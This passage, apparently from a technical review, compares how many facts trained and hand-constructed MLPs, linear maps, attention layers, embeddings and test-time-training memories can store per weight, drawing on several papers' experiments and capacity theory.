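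## How trained MLPs compare with linear maps and with constructed weights

Trained MLPs store several times more facts than the closed-form MLPs of the previous sections with the same number of weights. Researchers have measured this gap on random fact sets by finding either the largest set a given layer can learn or the smallest layer that can store a given set. It is much less clear whether trained MLPs also store more facts per weight than trained matrices.

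### Trained matrices and ReLU MLPs

Nichani and colleagues hold the layer fixed. They draw keys and values at random from the unit sphere, pair them one-to-one, and train on the cross-entropy loss for 16,384 steps with Adam. They count a fact set as stored if accuracy reaches 99% at any point during training.

For trained matrices, $d^2$ had to grow in proportion to $N\log N$, just as $md$ does for the trained ReLU MLPs described earlier.

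A matrix and a ReLU MLP can store different numbers of facts per weight even when their capacities grow at the same rate, because the constants of proportionality can differ. Also, $md$ is only half the number of weights in a ReLU MLP, whereas $d^2$ is the full number in a matrix. If a matrix and an MLP with $m = d$ learned equally many facts, the MLP would store half as many per weight.

The 99% criterion also affects the comparison. Under the Gaussian approximation used earlier, allowing 1% errors nearly doubles the capacity of a Hebbian matrix with $d = 1{,}000$, from about 13,200 facts at perfect recall to about 24,000 at 99% accuracy. The effect on a trained layer may be quite different, so a capacity at 99% is not directly comparable with one at 100%.

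### Trained gated MLPs and the encoder-decoder construction

Dugan and colleagues fix the fact set and search for the smallest hidden width that stores every fact. They train SwiGLU MLPs with biases, using Adam on the whole fact set at once for up to 20,000 steps, while the learning rate falls gradually from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$. The same random unit vectors serve as keys and values, and a random permutation assigns each key its value.

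Trained MLPs needed about 20 times fewer weights than the encoder-decoder construction, which itself needs 5 to 150 times fewer than the NTK construction.

The researchers also varied $N/d^2$ at $d = 32$, 64 and 128. For trained MLPs and for their own construction, the number of weights needed to store a given number of facts hardly depended on $d$. The NTK construction became much less efficient as the number of facts grew at a fixed $d$, and eventually failed.

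The clearest advantage of a trained MLP over a matrix is that it can store more facts in the same embeddings, with no visible increase in parameters per fact. Most of these experiments use $N = d^2/4$, which is 4,096 facts at $d = 128$. Under the formula conjectured by Barnfield and colleagues, a matrix at that dimension would store only about 1,800.

### What the encoder and decoder each waste

To find out where the factor of 20 comes from, Dugan and colleagues replaced parts of the construction with trained versions.

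| Encoder | Decoder | Approximate gain over the closed form |
|---|---|---|
| Closed form | Random | 1 |
| Trained | Random | 3 |
| Closed form | Trained | 4 |
| Trained | Trained | 8 |
| One MLP trained as a whole | | 20 |

The factors are rough. An 8-fold gain would leave a 2.5-fold gap to the fully trained MLP, but Dugan and colleagues put the remaining gap at about 4-fold.

Training only the encoder keeps the random codes fixed, so it tests how efficiently the hidden units reproduce them. The closed form solves for the $d$ weights in each row of $A$ and leaves $G$ random. Training can also adjust the $d$ weights in each row of $G$ and the unit's $\ell$ output weights, where $\ell$ is the length of the code. Based on the number of adjustable weights, an exact encoder could use up to $2 + \ell/d$ times fewer hidden units. For codes shorter than $d$, this factor is between 2 and 3, which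 is close to the observed gain. A trained encoder can use even fewer units by reproducing the codes only approximately, since the decoder tolerates small errors.

When only the decoder is trained, gradient descent chooses a code for each value and the matrix that expands it, and the closed-form encoder then reproduces the new codes exactly. The encoder's size is proportional to the code length $\ell$, so a fourfold gain means that the learned codes are about a quarter as long as random ones. By the earlier calculation, random codes need slightly more than $4\log_2 M$ numbers, so the learned ones need roughly $\log_2 M$, or one number for each bit of the answer.

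Even when the encoder and decoder are both trained, they have separate objectives. The encoder has to match fixed targets, and every answer has to pass through a short code. An MLP trained as a whole has neither restriction, so the last factor of 2.5 to 4 measures the combined effect of both. It isn't evidence about whether trained MLPs contain anything like an encoder and a decoder.

### Trained and constructed bilinear MLPs

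Garcia and colleagues ran a similar search with bilinear MLPs, also requiring perfect recall, at $d = 64$, 90 and 128 and with $N$ between $d^2/32$ and $d^2$. Their best construction, which fits the input matrices to the facts by least squares, needed 10 to 104 times fewer weights than the NTK construction and about 6 to 10 times more than trained MLPs. Their shorter summary of the work gives these ranges for their Hebbian MLPs in general, but in the paper they are for this data-dependent version.

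All three versions of the construction have the same architecture, so any difference in capacity comes only from how the weights are set. The gap between the plain and whitened versions shows how much capacity is lost by using the Hebbian rule, and the gap between the whitened and data-dependent versions shows how much is gained by fitting the input matrices to the facts.

Garcia and colleagues describe the whitened version as the first closed-form MLP to reach $N\log N$ growth in experiments. This seems to conflict with the earlier paper by Dugan and colleagues, which has many of the same authors and reports that the encoder-decoder construction matched the growth of trained MLPs.

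The estimate in the previous section suggests why the plain version has trouble in this test. Even with unlimited width, the plain version stores all its facts only while $8N\log N$ is below about $d^3/3$. At $d = 64$ this allows roughly 1,500 facts, but the largest fact set in the search has 4,096. Whitening removes much of the cross-talk that causes this limit.

The NTK baseline in this experiment uses the Hermite polynomial of degree 1, so its similarity between two keys is also the square of their inner product. Adding hidden units can't reduce the cross-talk that remains, which probably explains why the baseline's disadvantage varies so widely, from 10-fold to 104-fold. A version that uses a higher power of the inner product might do better on the largest fact sets.

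The remaining gap of 6 to 10 is harder to explain. Least squares pulls each output toward its value vector and penalizes scores that are too high, although argmax decoding only requires the right value to score highest. Cross-entropy loss gives little weight to facts that already have a large margin and more to those that are nearly wrong. Evening out the correct scores in this way accounts for a factor of four in a linear memory, so it could explain a good part of the gap here. Garcia and colleagues found that the gap stayed about the same when they stretched the embeddings.

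The factors of 6 to 10 and of 20 are relative to different trained MLPs, so the two papers don't show that the data-dependent construction is two or three times smaller than the encoder-decoder one.

| | Nichani and colleagues | Dugan and colleagues | Garcia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained layers | Linear, ReLU | SwiGLU | Bilinear |
| Weights, without biases | $d^2$, $2md$ | $3md$ | $3md$ |
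| Required accuracy | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Length of training | 16,384 steps | Up to 20,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
| Gate in the NTK baseline | None tested | Swish | ReLU |

### Does a trained MLP store more per weight than a matrix?

Neither of the two papers on gated MLPs includes a trained matrix, so a comparison has to combine several estimates. With random codes of $4\log_2 N$ numbers, the encoder-decoder construction has about $12\log_2 N$ weights per fact across all three matrices, or 0.083 bits per weight. If trained MLPs are 20 times smaller than this construction, they store about 1.7 bits per weight.

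For a matrix at $d = 128$, the limiting formula gives 0.72 bits per weight, but the conjectured correction for finite size raises this to about 1.2. The trained gated MLP's advantage is therefore a factor of roughly 1.4, which is too small to rely on because the factor of 20 is approximate, the codes in the experiments may have been shorter than the estimate, and the corrected formula omits terms that matter at this size.

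The evidence is therefore consistent with MLPs storing modestly more facts per weight than matrices, or no more. The large factors in these papers compare different ways of setting an MLP's weights, so they don't measure an advantage of MLPs over matrices.

The measured capacity of a trained layer is a lower bound on its true capacity, because a failed run may only mean that Adam did not find the right weights. The bound may be tighter for a matrix, where the cross-entropy loss is convex, than for an MLP. The gap between constructed MLPs and the best possible ones could therefore be larger than 20.

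These experiments also count weights, not bits. A trained MLP might need more precision per weight than a Hebbian one, in which case rounding would remove part of its advantage. Testing this would require repeating the search with 8-bit or 4-bit weights.

### Exact constants for yes/no labels

Statistical physics gives more precise constants for a simpler problem, in which the network has a single yes-or-no output. The simplest such network is the perceptron, a single linear classifier. Cover's theorem gives it a capacity of two random labels per weight. In 1988 Elizabeth Gardner got the same figure by calculating the fraction of all weight vectors that produce every label correctly, and finding the number of labels per weight at which that fraction falls to zero.

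Her method also covers classifiers whose correct answers must all exceed the threshold by a margin of $\kappa$ standard deviations of the classifier's output. The number of labels per weight, $\alpha(\kappa)$, then follows the formula that Barnfield and colleagues derived for shortlists, with $\kappa$ in place of $q$. It equals 2 at $\kappa = 0$ and about 0.52 at $\kappa = 1$.

Requiring a margin extends the perceptron result to facts with many possible values. The right value must score higher than the largest of about $N$ wrong scores, which is $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above zero. For a large margin $\kappa$, the perceptron's capacity $\alpha(\kappa)$ is close to $1/\kappa^2$, so setting $\kappa = \sqrt{2\log N}$ gives $N/d^2 \approx 1/(2\log N)$, which is the exact threshold for a linear memory. The perceptron stores 2 bits per weight and the linear memory stores 0.72, because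 the linear memory uses much of its capacity to keep the scores of wrong values low.

For networks with a hidden layer, most calculations assume a tree, in which each hidden unit sees its own separate part of the input and the output weights are fixed. With very many hidden units, the simplest version of the calculation gives

$$\alpha = 2\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(z)^2]}{\mathrm{Var}[\sigma(z)]}$$

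labels per weight, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian. In terms of the Hermite polynomials introduced earlier, this is twice the average degree of the activation, with each degree weighted by its squared coefficient. The reason is that a small change in the weights changes a component of degree $r$ about $r$ times as much as a linear one, so the same range of weights contains more distinct functions.

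| Activation in a tree network | Labels per weight, simplest calculation |
|---|---|
| Linear | 2 |
| ReLU | 2.93 |
| $z^2$ | 4 |
| Sign | No limit |

For nonlinear activations, these figures tend to be too high. The successful weights can split into many separate clusters, but the simplest calculation assumes they form one connected cloud. In 2019 Baldassi, Malatesta and Zecchina allowed for one level of clustering and lowered the ReLU figure to about 2.66. For sign units, capacity grows without limit, but only about as fast as the square root of the logarithm of the number of units. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan showed in 2021 that this difference between sign units and ReLU comes from smoothness. The sign function jumps, which makes its average degree infinite.

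A ReLU layer thus stores only about a third more labels per weight than a perceptron. But a tree is a poor model of a transformer's MLP, because every hidden unit in the MLP receives the whole key. Nishiyama and Ohzeki studied fully connected two-layer networks in 2024 and again found a finite capacity per weight at infinite width.

Multiplying the linear threshold by one of these constants is not enough to predict the capacity of an MLP with many values. The MLP's $d$ outputs share the same hidden units, and the tree calculations hold the output matrix fixed, although it contains between a third and a half of the weights. The formula with the margin extends to many values for a matrix, but ReLU, gated and bilinear MLPs have no proven threshold of this kind.

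### Writing the weights by hand

The gap between trained and constructed MLPs also shows how well we understand the trained ones, since anyone who knew how a trained MLP stores its facts should be able to write down weights that do the same. In a public challenge in 2026, entrants tried to construct such weights. Each fact consists of two input tokens and a random label. The network embeds each token, using a separate set of embeddings for each position, then adds the two embeddings, applies a ReLU and predicts the label from the result. The rules allow closed-form calculations but forbid gradient descent.

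Unlike the earlier experiments, this task has keys that are sums and embeddings that are adjustable. Because the keys are sums, additive scores can't solve the task in general. The embeddings feed directly into the hidden units and replace the input matrix.

The organizers' solution assigns each label a set of hidden units and chooses the input weights so that all of those units output zero whenever that label is correct. Each unit has a negative output weight for every label it is assigned to. The correct label therefore scores zero, and a wrong label scores below zero if at least one of its units is active.

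At 90% accuracy, the hand-coded weights stored about 10 times fewer facts than trained ones, and the number of facts grew with network size at almost the same rate for both. At 100% accuracy, the gap reached about 27-fold and widened as the networks grew. Training only the output weights by gradient descent shrank the gap to about 3.5-fold at both accuracy levels. The output weights must therefore account for most of the hand-coded solution's shortfall at 100% accuracy. An early adaptation of the encoder-decoder construction by Dugan and colleagues stored more facts than either version, but far fewer than fully trained weights.

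The trained networks seemed to mark a label by which hidden units were active, while the hand-coded networks marked it by which units were inactive. The trained networks' weights were spread over a continuous range, especially when the network held nearly as many facts as it could, whereas the hand-coded input weights took only three values.

One reply to the challenge describes a network that training did not fill to capacity. The network, which had normalization layers and no biases, learned at most 504 facts when trained with Adam. The same architecture without normalization learned 672 facts in one run, and the normalized network also stored all 672 when those weights were copied into it, so its capacity was at least a third higher than training had reached. Copying works because normalization only multiplies the scores by a positive number, which leaves their order unchanged.

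Another reply reported a closed-form solution for bilinear layers in which the stored facts support one another, so adding one fact means adjusting all the others. The reply gave no derivation, and its author could not transfer the solution to a ReLU MLP. If trained bilinear layers work this way, their facts have no separate locations in the weights, and editing one fact would require changing the whole matrix.

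An organizer later reported that AI agents had found hand-coded weights that stored about as many facts as trained ones, and sometimes slightly more. These weights were still unpublished at the time. The agents' next task was to find weights that also resemble the trained ones, because two networks can store the same number of facts in entirely different ways.

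## Using a stored fact inside a transformer

All the capacities so far assume that the layer receives exactly the key it stored. In a transformer, the MLP receives the attention layer's output, a weighted average of vectors from many positions in the text. If attention puts 90% of its weight on the key and 10% on unrelated words, the result, rescaled to unit length, can be up to about 0.11 away from the stored key. An MLP that recalls a fact with a margin close to zero may then give the wrong answer.

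### How far a key can move

How much noise a layer can tolerate depends on how fast its output changes. A layer has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ if moving the key by a distance $\varepsilon$ never moves the output by more than $\Lambda\varepsilon$. For unit-length values, $v_i - v_j$ has length at most 2, so the right value's lead over a wrong one changes by at most $2\Lambda\varepsilon$. The fact is safe if

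$$\text{margin} > 2\Lambda\varepsilon.$$

Only the ratio of margin to $\Lambda$ matters, because multiplying the output matrix by ten multiplies both by ten. This ratio is very small for the slab networks described earlier. Their output can change completely when a key moves by $10^{-5}$, so a transformer cannot make use of their capacity on clean keys.

Garcia and colleagues call the largest distance between a stored key and any query that attention can produce for it the attention noise ceiling, $\varepsilon_\text{attn}$. Their theorem covers a transformer block with their bilinear MLP and isotropic embeddings. The block stores $N$ facts in order $N\log N$ MLP weights if the smallest margin on clean keys is at least some constant $c_0$ and

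$$\varepsilon_\text{attn} \;\lesssim\; \frac{c_0}{\Lambda_K}\sqrt{\frac{d}{N\log N}}.$$

The paper's main text describes $\Lambda_K$ as the Lipschitz constant of the MLP, but the proof uses the Lipschitz constant of the similarity $K$ between a stored key and the query. A disturbance can change all $N$ similarities, each by up to $\Lambda_K\varepsilon$. In a fact's margin, each change is multiplied by an inner product with magnitude about $1/\sqrt d$ and random sign, so together the changes shift the margin by about $\Lambda_K\varepsilon\sqrt{N/d}$. The logarithm accounts for the fact whose margin falls the most.

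The condition becomes stricter as the number of stored facts grows. At fixed $d$, going from 10,000 to 40,000 facts cuts the noise that the theorem allows by slightly more than half. As facts are added, the block therefore keeps the optimal rate only if attention becomes more precise or $d$ also grows.

The theorem allows for a disturbance that changes every similarity by the maximum amount, but a random disturbance does much less damage. By a rough calculation, a random disturbance of length $\varepsilon$ perpendicular to the key increases the cross-talk in this memory by a factor of $1 + \varepsilon^2$ relative to the signal, which is a 9% increase for $\varepsilon = 0.3$. In a test with 256 facts at $d = 64$ and $m = 512$, Garcia and colleagues moved the keys in random directions and found that the smallest margin fell about linearly with $\varepsilon$.

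### A recall task with junk tokens

To test whether a transformer can use a fact-storing MLP, Dugan and colleagues designed a task called Synthetic Sequential Factual Recall. The input is a string of junk tokens with one key among them, and the transformer has to output the key's value at the end. The junk tokens represent words like "the capital of" and "is", which surround the key in a sentence but do not identify the answer.

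Garcia and colleagues used a version of this task to separate the effect of noise from the effect of training. They trained an attention layer to find the key and pass it on, froze it, and then inserted trained MLPs of different widths, each trained on 2,048 facts at $d = 128$. The MLPs reached perfect accuracy on clean keys at a smaller width than the transformer did. The transformer reached it only at widths where the smallest margin was clearly above zero. Because the frozen attention layer could not adapt to the MLP, this difference must come from the queries it delivered.

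The noise ceiling rose as the number of junk tokens increased from 2 to 16. This is expected with softmax attention. If the key's attention score exceeds each junk token's by a fixed amount, every additional junk token takes a little more weight away from the key.

The training objective also affects how well an MLP works inside a transformer. In a related task with 16,384 facts about books and their authors, an MLP trained on cross-entropy loss recalled every fact when tested alone, but the transformer containing it reached only about 90% accuracy. When Garcia and colleagues instead trained the MLP to reproduce the full value vectors by minimizing squared error, the transformer reached 99.8%. A standalone MLP only has to rank the right value first, but the rest of the transformer may need an output closer to the value vector itself.

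### Capacity inside the transformer

To measure capacity, both groups froze a fact-storing MLP, inserted it into a one-layer transformer and trained the attention layer. They then searched for the smallest MLP that still let the transformer recall the facts.

Garcia and colleagues constructed MLPs to store 64 to 8,192 facts at $d = 128$. The number of weights grew about as $N\log N$, where $N$ is the number of facts. Their data-dependent construction needed 15 to 63 times fewer weights than the NTK construction and at most 3 times more than trained MLPs.

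On clean keys, the same construction needed 6 to 10 times more weights than trained MLPs. The gap may be smaller inside a transformer because the search on clean keys picks the smallest trained MLP that stores every fact. Such an MLP probably has some margins close to zero, so it has to grow before a transformer can use it. The constructed MLP may tolerate more noise, since its target outputs are the value vectors. The two searches also covered different dimensions and numbers of facts, so this explanation would need a direct test.

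Dugan and colleagues compared trained SwiGLU and ReLU MLPs on the same task, for 256 to 16,384 facts at $d = 128$. The smallest SwiGLU and ReLU MLPs that gave the transformer 99% accuracy had almost the same number of weights. They conclude that storage in this setting depends on the number of parameters, not the type of MLP. This is the most direct comparison of gated and ungated layers among the experiments on random fact sets described here.

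### Capacity against usability

Whitening helps an MLP store facts when the embeddings have preferred directions, but Dugan and colleagues found that it also makes the MLP harder for a transformer to use. They measured two quantities:

$$\text{capacity} = \frac{\text{facts the MLP stores}}{\text{all facts}}, \qquad \text{usability} = \frac{\text{transformer's accuracy}}{\text{capacity}}.$$

Here capacity means the share of a given fact set that one MLP stores, not the largest number of facts it could store. The researchers trained an MLP at each level of whitening, from none to full, for embeddings with different amounts of stretching. With more whitening, the MLPs stored more of the facts, but the transformer could retrieve a smaller share of what they stored. Both ReLU and SwiGLU MLPs showed this trade-off.

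The Lipschitz constant may explain this. Undoing a tenfold squeeze of the values puts a factor of ten into the MLP's output matrix, so the output can change up to ten times as fast in that direction. Dugan and colleagues estimated how fast the scores change around 100 randomly chosen keys and took the largest rate. MLPs with a higher maximum rate were less usable.

They attribute this to training, because gradient descent converges poorly when a small change in the weights has a large effect on the loss. Noise in the queries would produce the same correlation. Their experiment can't distinguish the two explanations because they trained the attention layer around each MLP, although they tried five learning rates and kept the best result. The experiment with frozen attention shows that noise alone can make stored facts unusable, but it didn't vary the whitening.

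### Replacing the whole MLP

A transformer can answer correctly without using its MLP, because the attention weights may have stored the facts during training. To rule this out, Dugan and colleagues replace the MLP after training with another one that stores different facts, and change nothing else. If the transformer gives the new answers, it must be reading them from the MLP. They call its accuracy on the new facts "fact-adaptive accuracy", and the capacity results above use this measure.

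The transformers passed this test only after Dugan and colleagues changed the architecture. They froze the embeddings and used the same ones in the transformer and the MLP, removed the residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output), and fixed the attention layer's value and output matrices to the identity. These restrictions leave few places to store the facts other than the MLP. The test therefore shows that a transformer can learn to look facts up in an MLP, but it doesn't show that ordinary transformers do this.

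When Garcia and colleagues instead measured accuracy on the facts used in training, transformers with trained MLPs or with their constructions stored 2 to 8 times as many facts as in the stricter test, for the same number of MLP weights. The NTK construction's poor growth also disappeared. They infer that the attention layer stored some of the facts. Part of the difference may come from the accuracy threshold, which was 99% here and 100% in the stricter test.

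Replacing the MLP can also edit facts. In the task with books and authors, Garcia and colleagues changed 10% of the 16,384 facts, trained a new MLP on the full revised set and swapped it in. This achieved an edit score of 0.999, which combines accuracy on changed facts, on rephrased questions about them and on unchanged facts. The best of three methods that adjust the existing weights scored 0.550. Perplexity on the other words, a measure of how badly the model predicts them, rose by only 2%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because swapping requires a complete list of the facts in the MLP, and nobody has such a list for a pretrained language model.

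### Attention as a linear memory

Attention can store facts because each attention head contains a linear memory. A head's query and key matrices determine which positions it attends to, and its value and output matrices apply a linear map of rank $d_h$ to the vectors at those positions. With $H$ heads, the layer has $4Hdd_h$ weights.

Nichani and colleagues study a task with $S$ subjects and $R$ relations, in which one subject and one relation appear among noise tokens. The embeddings are random, and no two relations share an answer. Let $D$ be the largest number of different answers that any one relation has. Their Theorem 3 covers a layer with attention only, and their Theorem 4 adds an MLP whose activation is a polynomial of high enough degree. Each theorem guarantees perfect accuracy under the conditions below, which are stated up to logarithmic factors.

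| Quantity | Attention only | Attention and MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding dimension $d$ | At least $R$ and at least $D$ | Only logarithmic factors |
| Total head width $Hd_h$ | At least $S + R$ | At least $S + R$ |
| MLP width $m$ | No MLP | At least the number of facts that share any one answer |
| MLP size $md$ | No MLP | At least $SR$ |

As in the earlier example of France and its capital, the attention-only layer finds the answer as the overlap of two candidate sets, but here each set comes from a separate head. The value matrix of the head that attends to "France" outputs the sum of the vectors for everything the model has stored about France, and the head that attends to "capital" outputs the sum of the vectors for all capitals. Paris scores about 2 because it is in both sums, while Tokyo is only in the second and scores about 1.

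Cross-talk shifts these scores slightly. Nichani and colleagues prove that each head's contribution to any score is within $1/5$ of its ideal value of 0 or 1, so Paris scores at least 1.6 and no other answer scores more than 1.4.

Each subject and each relation belongs to one head, and a head can handle about $d_h$ of them, so the total head width has to reach $S + R$. The embedding dimension has to reach both $R$ and $D$ because a subject's output is a sum of up to $R$ answer vectors and a relation's output is a sum of up to $D$. Using separate heads lets the layer store more than a single $d \times d$ matrix could. But the final score is still additive, so the exclusive-or limit applies when relations share answers.

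Together, the conditions require $Hdd_h$ to be at least $(S+R)\max(R, D)$. This is of order $SR$, the number of facts, only if there are at least as many subjects as relations and no relation has many more than $R$ answers. For example, 1,000 subjects and 10 relations that each give every subject a different answer make 10,000 facts, but $Hdd_h$ has to be about a million before logarithmic factors. The MLP version needs $md$ to be only about 10,000 before those factors, because it can map each sum of a subject and a relation to its own answer.

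Nichani and colleagues trained one-layer transformers of many shapes and searched for the largest fact set that each could learn with 99% accuracy. The number of facts grew in proportion to the total number of attention and MLP weights, which suggests that both parts can store facts at once. They also fixed a set of 1,024 facts, with 32 subjects, 32 relations and 8 answers per relation, and varied the sizes of the two parts. Accuracy stayed close to 100% when they shrank the MLP and added attention weights, or did the reverse. But below a certain amount of attention, a larger MLP no longer helped. The theorems also predict this, since even the version with an MLP needs enough heads to pick out the subject and the relation.

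A model can learn the two candidate sets at different times during training. Nichani and colleagues prove that if there are many more subjects than relations, a simplified model with linear attention and orthogonal embeddings first learns which answers go with each relation. At that stage, it answers a question about the capital of France with a random capital. In a run with 8 answers per relation, the loss stayed near $\log 8$ for a while before the model learned to use the subject.

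### Facts in the embeddings

As the first section mentioned, Ravfogel and colleagues let the embeddings depend on the facts. Each of their $R$ relations matches $N$ subjects one-to-one with the same $N$ possible answers, which additive scores can't handle in general. The construction works as follows:

1. Each answer gets a code of $6\log_2 N$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$.
2. A subject's embedding consists of $R$ blocks, one per relation, and each block contains the code of the answer for that relation. Anna's embedding might contain the code for Rome in the birthplace block and the code for Paris in the block for place of death.
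3. The embedding of relation $j$ is zero except for one extra coordinate, which contains the number $j$. Attention adds the subject's and the relation's embeddings.
4. An MLP with two hidden layers erases every block except block $j$ and outputs what is left.

To erase blocks, the MLP first computes $f = 2|\ell - j|$ for each block $\ell$, which takes two ReLU units. It then replaces each number $v$ in the block with

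$$\max(0,\, v - f) - \max(0,\, -v - f).$$

In block $j$, $f$ is zero and the result is $v$. In every other block $f$ is at least 2, so both terms are zero. The MLP's weights are the same for every fact set, so they contain no facts. Ravfogel and colleagues also give a version with no MLP, in which $R$ attention heads each read one block.

If every subject-relation pair has a different answer, the model needs neither an MLP nor special heads. Ravfogel and colleagues define each answer's embedding as a code for its subject followed by a code for its relation. The sum that attention outputs then equals the answer's embedding, so the facts are stored in the answer embeddings.

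### Counting the bits again

The shared-answer setting has $(N!)^R$ possible fact sets. By the counting bound, a model that can store whichever one it is given needs at least $R\log_2(N!)$ bits across all its parameters, including the embedding tables. For $N = 4{,}096$ and $R = 16$, this is about 690,000 bits for 65,536 facts.

The construction uses 72 signs for each answer, although 12 bits would be enough to name one of 4,096 answers. The subject table therefore contains about 4.7 million bits, nearly seven times the minimum. The construction moves the storage from the MLP to this table but doesn't reduce it. Ravfogel and colleagues see the advantage in computation, because looking up one row of a table takes little of it, while a large MLP uses all its weights for every token.

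The same count shows that the trained networks must have used their embedding tables to store the facts. A one-layer transformer with learned embeddings and $d = 64$ reached 99% accuracy on a fact set of this size. To store the facts by itself, its MLP of about 33,000 weights would have to hold about 21 bits per weight, which is implausible for a trained network. The input and output embedding tables together had about 524,000 weights, so they would need to hold only 1.3 bits per weight, which is plausible.

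Ravfogel and colleagues also measured how the required dimension $d$ grows, using 8 relations and 128 to 32,768 subjects. With learned embeddings, $d$ had to grow only with $\log N$. With random, frozen input embeddings, it grew roughly as $\sqrt N$ when the MLP's width was $4d$ and roughly as $N$ when the width was fixed at 64. In both frozen cases, the number of MLP weights therefore grew about in proportion to the number of facts. But training could still change the output tables, so even in these cases the MLP may not have stored all the facts.

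### Keeping the MLP and replacing the embeddings

In the transfer test from the first section, Ravfogel and colleagues replaced the embeddings instead of the MLP. After training, they fitted one linear map per relation to predict the vector of a subject's answer from the subject's embedding. With learned embeddings and a large enough $d$, these maps were almost perfectly accurate on subjects left out of the fit. They then drew new random facts, used the maps to work out which embeddings would encode them, and put these embeddings into the trained network without changing any other weights. They report substantial accuracy on the new facts, but accuracy near chance in networks trained with frozen embeddings.

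Perfect transfer would be surprising, because each new embedding has $d$ numbers but has to satisfy $Rd$ equations, so in general the procedure can only find a least-squares approximation.

Networks that are too small also make different errors depending on whether their embeddings are learned or frozen. With learned embeddings and $d = 48$, accuracy on the same 65,536 facts was 59%, and 84% of the errors were the right subject's answer to a different relation, such as Anna's place of death instead of her birthplace. If the errors were random, only 0.4% would be of this kind. In a network with frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, 39% were. When the blocks have too few dimensions, they overlap, and the MLP can no longer separate one answer from the others.

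It is less clear how far this applies to pretrained language models. Ravfogel and colleagues tested three of them on facts from Wikipedia that each model could recall. A linear map from the subject's vector picked the first token of the right answer from the whole vocabulary 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. But the maps worked best on vectors from about three quarters of the way through the network, after many MLPs had added to them. The answers may therefore have come from the MLPs' weights rather than the embedding table.

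## Linear and MLP memories that are written while a model reads

Attention keeps the key and value vectors of every earlier token, so its storage grows with the length of the text. Some sequence models replace attention with a fixed-size memory, updating its weights at every token and resetting them for each new text. This memory stores associations from the current text, such as between an invoice and its number, instead of facts from training. It can be a matrix or an MLP, so researchers can compare the two within one architecture.

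### One gradient step per token

At each token, the layer computes a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$. The memory $f$ takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\frac12\|f(k) - v\|^2$, and the layer then outputs $f(q)$. For a matrix, $f(k) = Wk$, and a step of size $\eta$ gives

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,(Wk - v)\,k^\top.$$

This is the delta rule, which Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published in 1960. The Hebbian rule adds $vk^\top$, while the delta rule first subtracts from $v$ what $W$ already returns for $k$. With a unit-length key and $\eta = 1$, the memory returns exactly $v$ for $k$ after the step, but the values it returns for earlier keys change slightly. If an empty memory stores two pairs whose keys have inner product 0.1, it returns $0.99v_1 + 0.1v_2$ for the first key.

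For a two-layer MLP, $f(k) = B\,\sigma(Ak)$. With the error $e = f(k) - v$, the same kind of step changes both matrices:

$$B \leftarrow B - \eta\,e\,\sigma(Ak)^\top, \qquad A \leftarrow A - \eta\,\bigl(B^\top e \odot \sigma'(Ak)\bigr)\,k^\top.$$

The update to the output matrix $B$ follows the delta rule, with the hidden activations as keys. Updating $A$ changes the hidden units, which can affect the output for any key stored earlier.

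Ordinary training sets everything else, including the step size and the maps that produce keys, values and queries. The network can therefore learn to give different items nearly perpendicular keys, which the theorems for fixed random embeddings don't account for.

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced two versions of such layers, called test-time-training (TTT) layers. TTT-Linear stores its memory in a square matrix, and TTT-MLP uses a two-layer MLP with a hidden width four times that of the input. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) added momentum, which carries part of each change over to the next token, and a forgetting factor, which shrinks old weights. Gated DeltaNet, the usual matrix baseline, combines the delta rule with forgetting.

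*Titans* argues for an MLP memory on the grounds that a matrix can only fit a linear relation between keys and values, while an MLP with two or more layers can represent more functions. This argument concerns which functions a memory can represent, not how many key-value pairs it can store. *Titans* also reports that deeper memories work better in practice. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that missing code and unspecified design choices made the original results difficult to reproduce.

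### Capacity claims based on exact recall

*ATLAS* (Behrouz, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives limits on how many pairs three kinds of memory can store. Its limit for a $d \times d$ matrix is order $d$ pairs, because the proof requires exact recall. As described earlier, the same matrix can store order $d^2/\log N$ pairs if the right value only has to score highest.

Behrouz and colleagues' result for polynomial features also assumes exact recall. The memory is still a matrix, but it acts on all products of up to $p$ coordinates of the key. There are $\binom{d+p}{p}$ such features, counting the constant, so the limit on stored pairs rises to order $d^p$. They present this as a way to get super-linear capacity, but the matrix needs a column for every feature, so the number of pairs grows faster than $d$ but no faster than the number of weights.

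Their theorem for MLPs has a more serious problem. It states that an MLP can store at least order $d^2$ pairs with linearly independent keys, but $d$ dimensions contain at most $d$ such keys. The proof assumes that the same hidden units are active for every key, so the MLP acts on the keys as a single linear map plus a constant. The proof's inequality then limits the MLP to $d$ pairs, the same limit as for a matrix. The ReLU constructions described earlier avoid that limit by activating different units for different keys.

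As counted earlier, exact recall needs at least $d$ weights and at most one hidden unit per pair. The table applies these limits at $d = 128$.

| Memory | Pairs recalled exactly | Weights | Weights per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | 128 | 16,384 | 128 |
| Matrix on products of up to 2 coordinates | 8,385 | 1,073,280 | 128 |
| MLP with $m = 512$ | 512 to 1,024 | 131,072 | 128 to 256 |

So when recall must be exact, polynomial features and MLPs store no more pairs per weight than a matrix does. They only allow a larger memory for keys of the same dimension.

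A memory that takes one step per pair may fall short of both the exact-recall limit and the ranking limit. By a rough calculation for a matrix with random unit-length keys and $\eta = 1$, each write erases on average $1/d$ of the value stored for an earlier key. At $d = 128$, about 37% of a value remains after 128 further writes, and less than 0.1% after 1,000. The memory recalls its latest pairs almost exactly and loses the older ones, so it holds only about the number of pairs given by the exact-recall limit.

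A smaller step erases less. With $\eta = d/N$ for $N$ pairs, the oldest value is still about 37% as strong as the newest, and the matrix resembles a Hebbian sum. It can then rank on the order of $d^2/\log N$ values correctly, but its outputs are mostly cross-talk. The step size therefore helps determine which of the two limits applies.

### Updating an MLP in parallel

A matrix memory is fast to train because its update is linear in $W$. The matrix after a chunk of tokens equals the starting matrix times one known matrix, plus a second known matrix, so a GPU can process the whole chunk with a few large matrix products. In an MLP memory, each gradient depends nonlinearly on the weights after the previous token's update, so an exact calculation must process the tokens one at a time.

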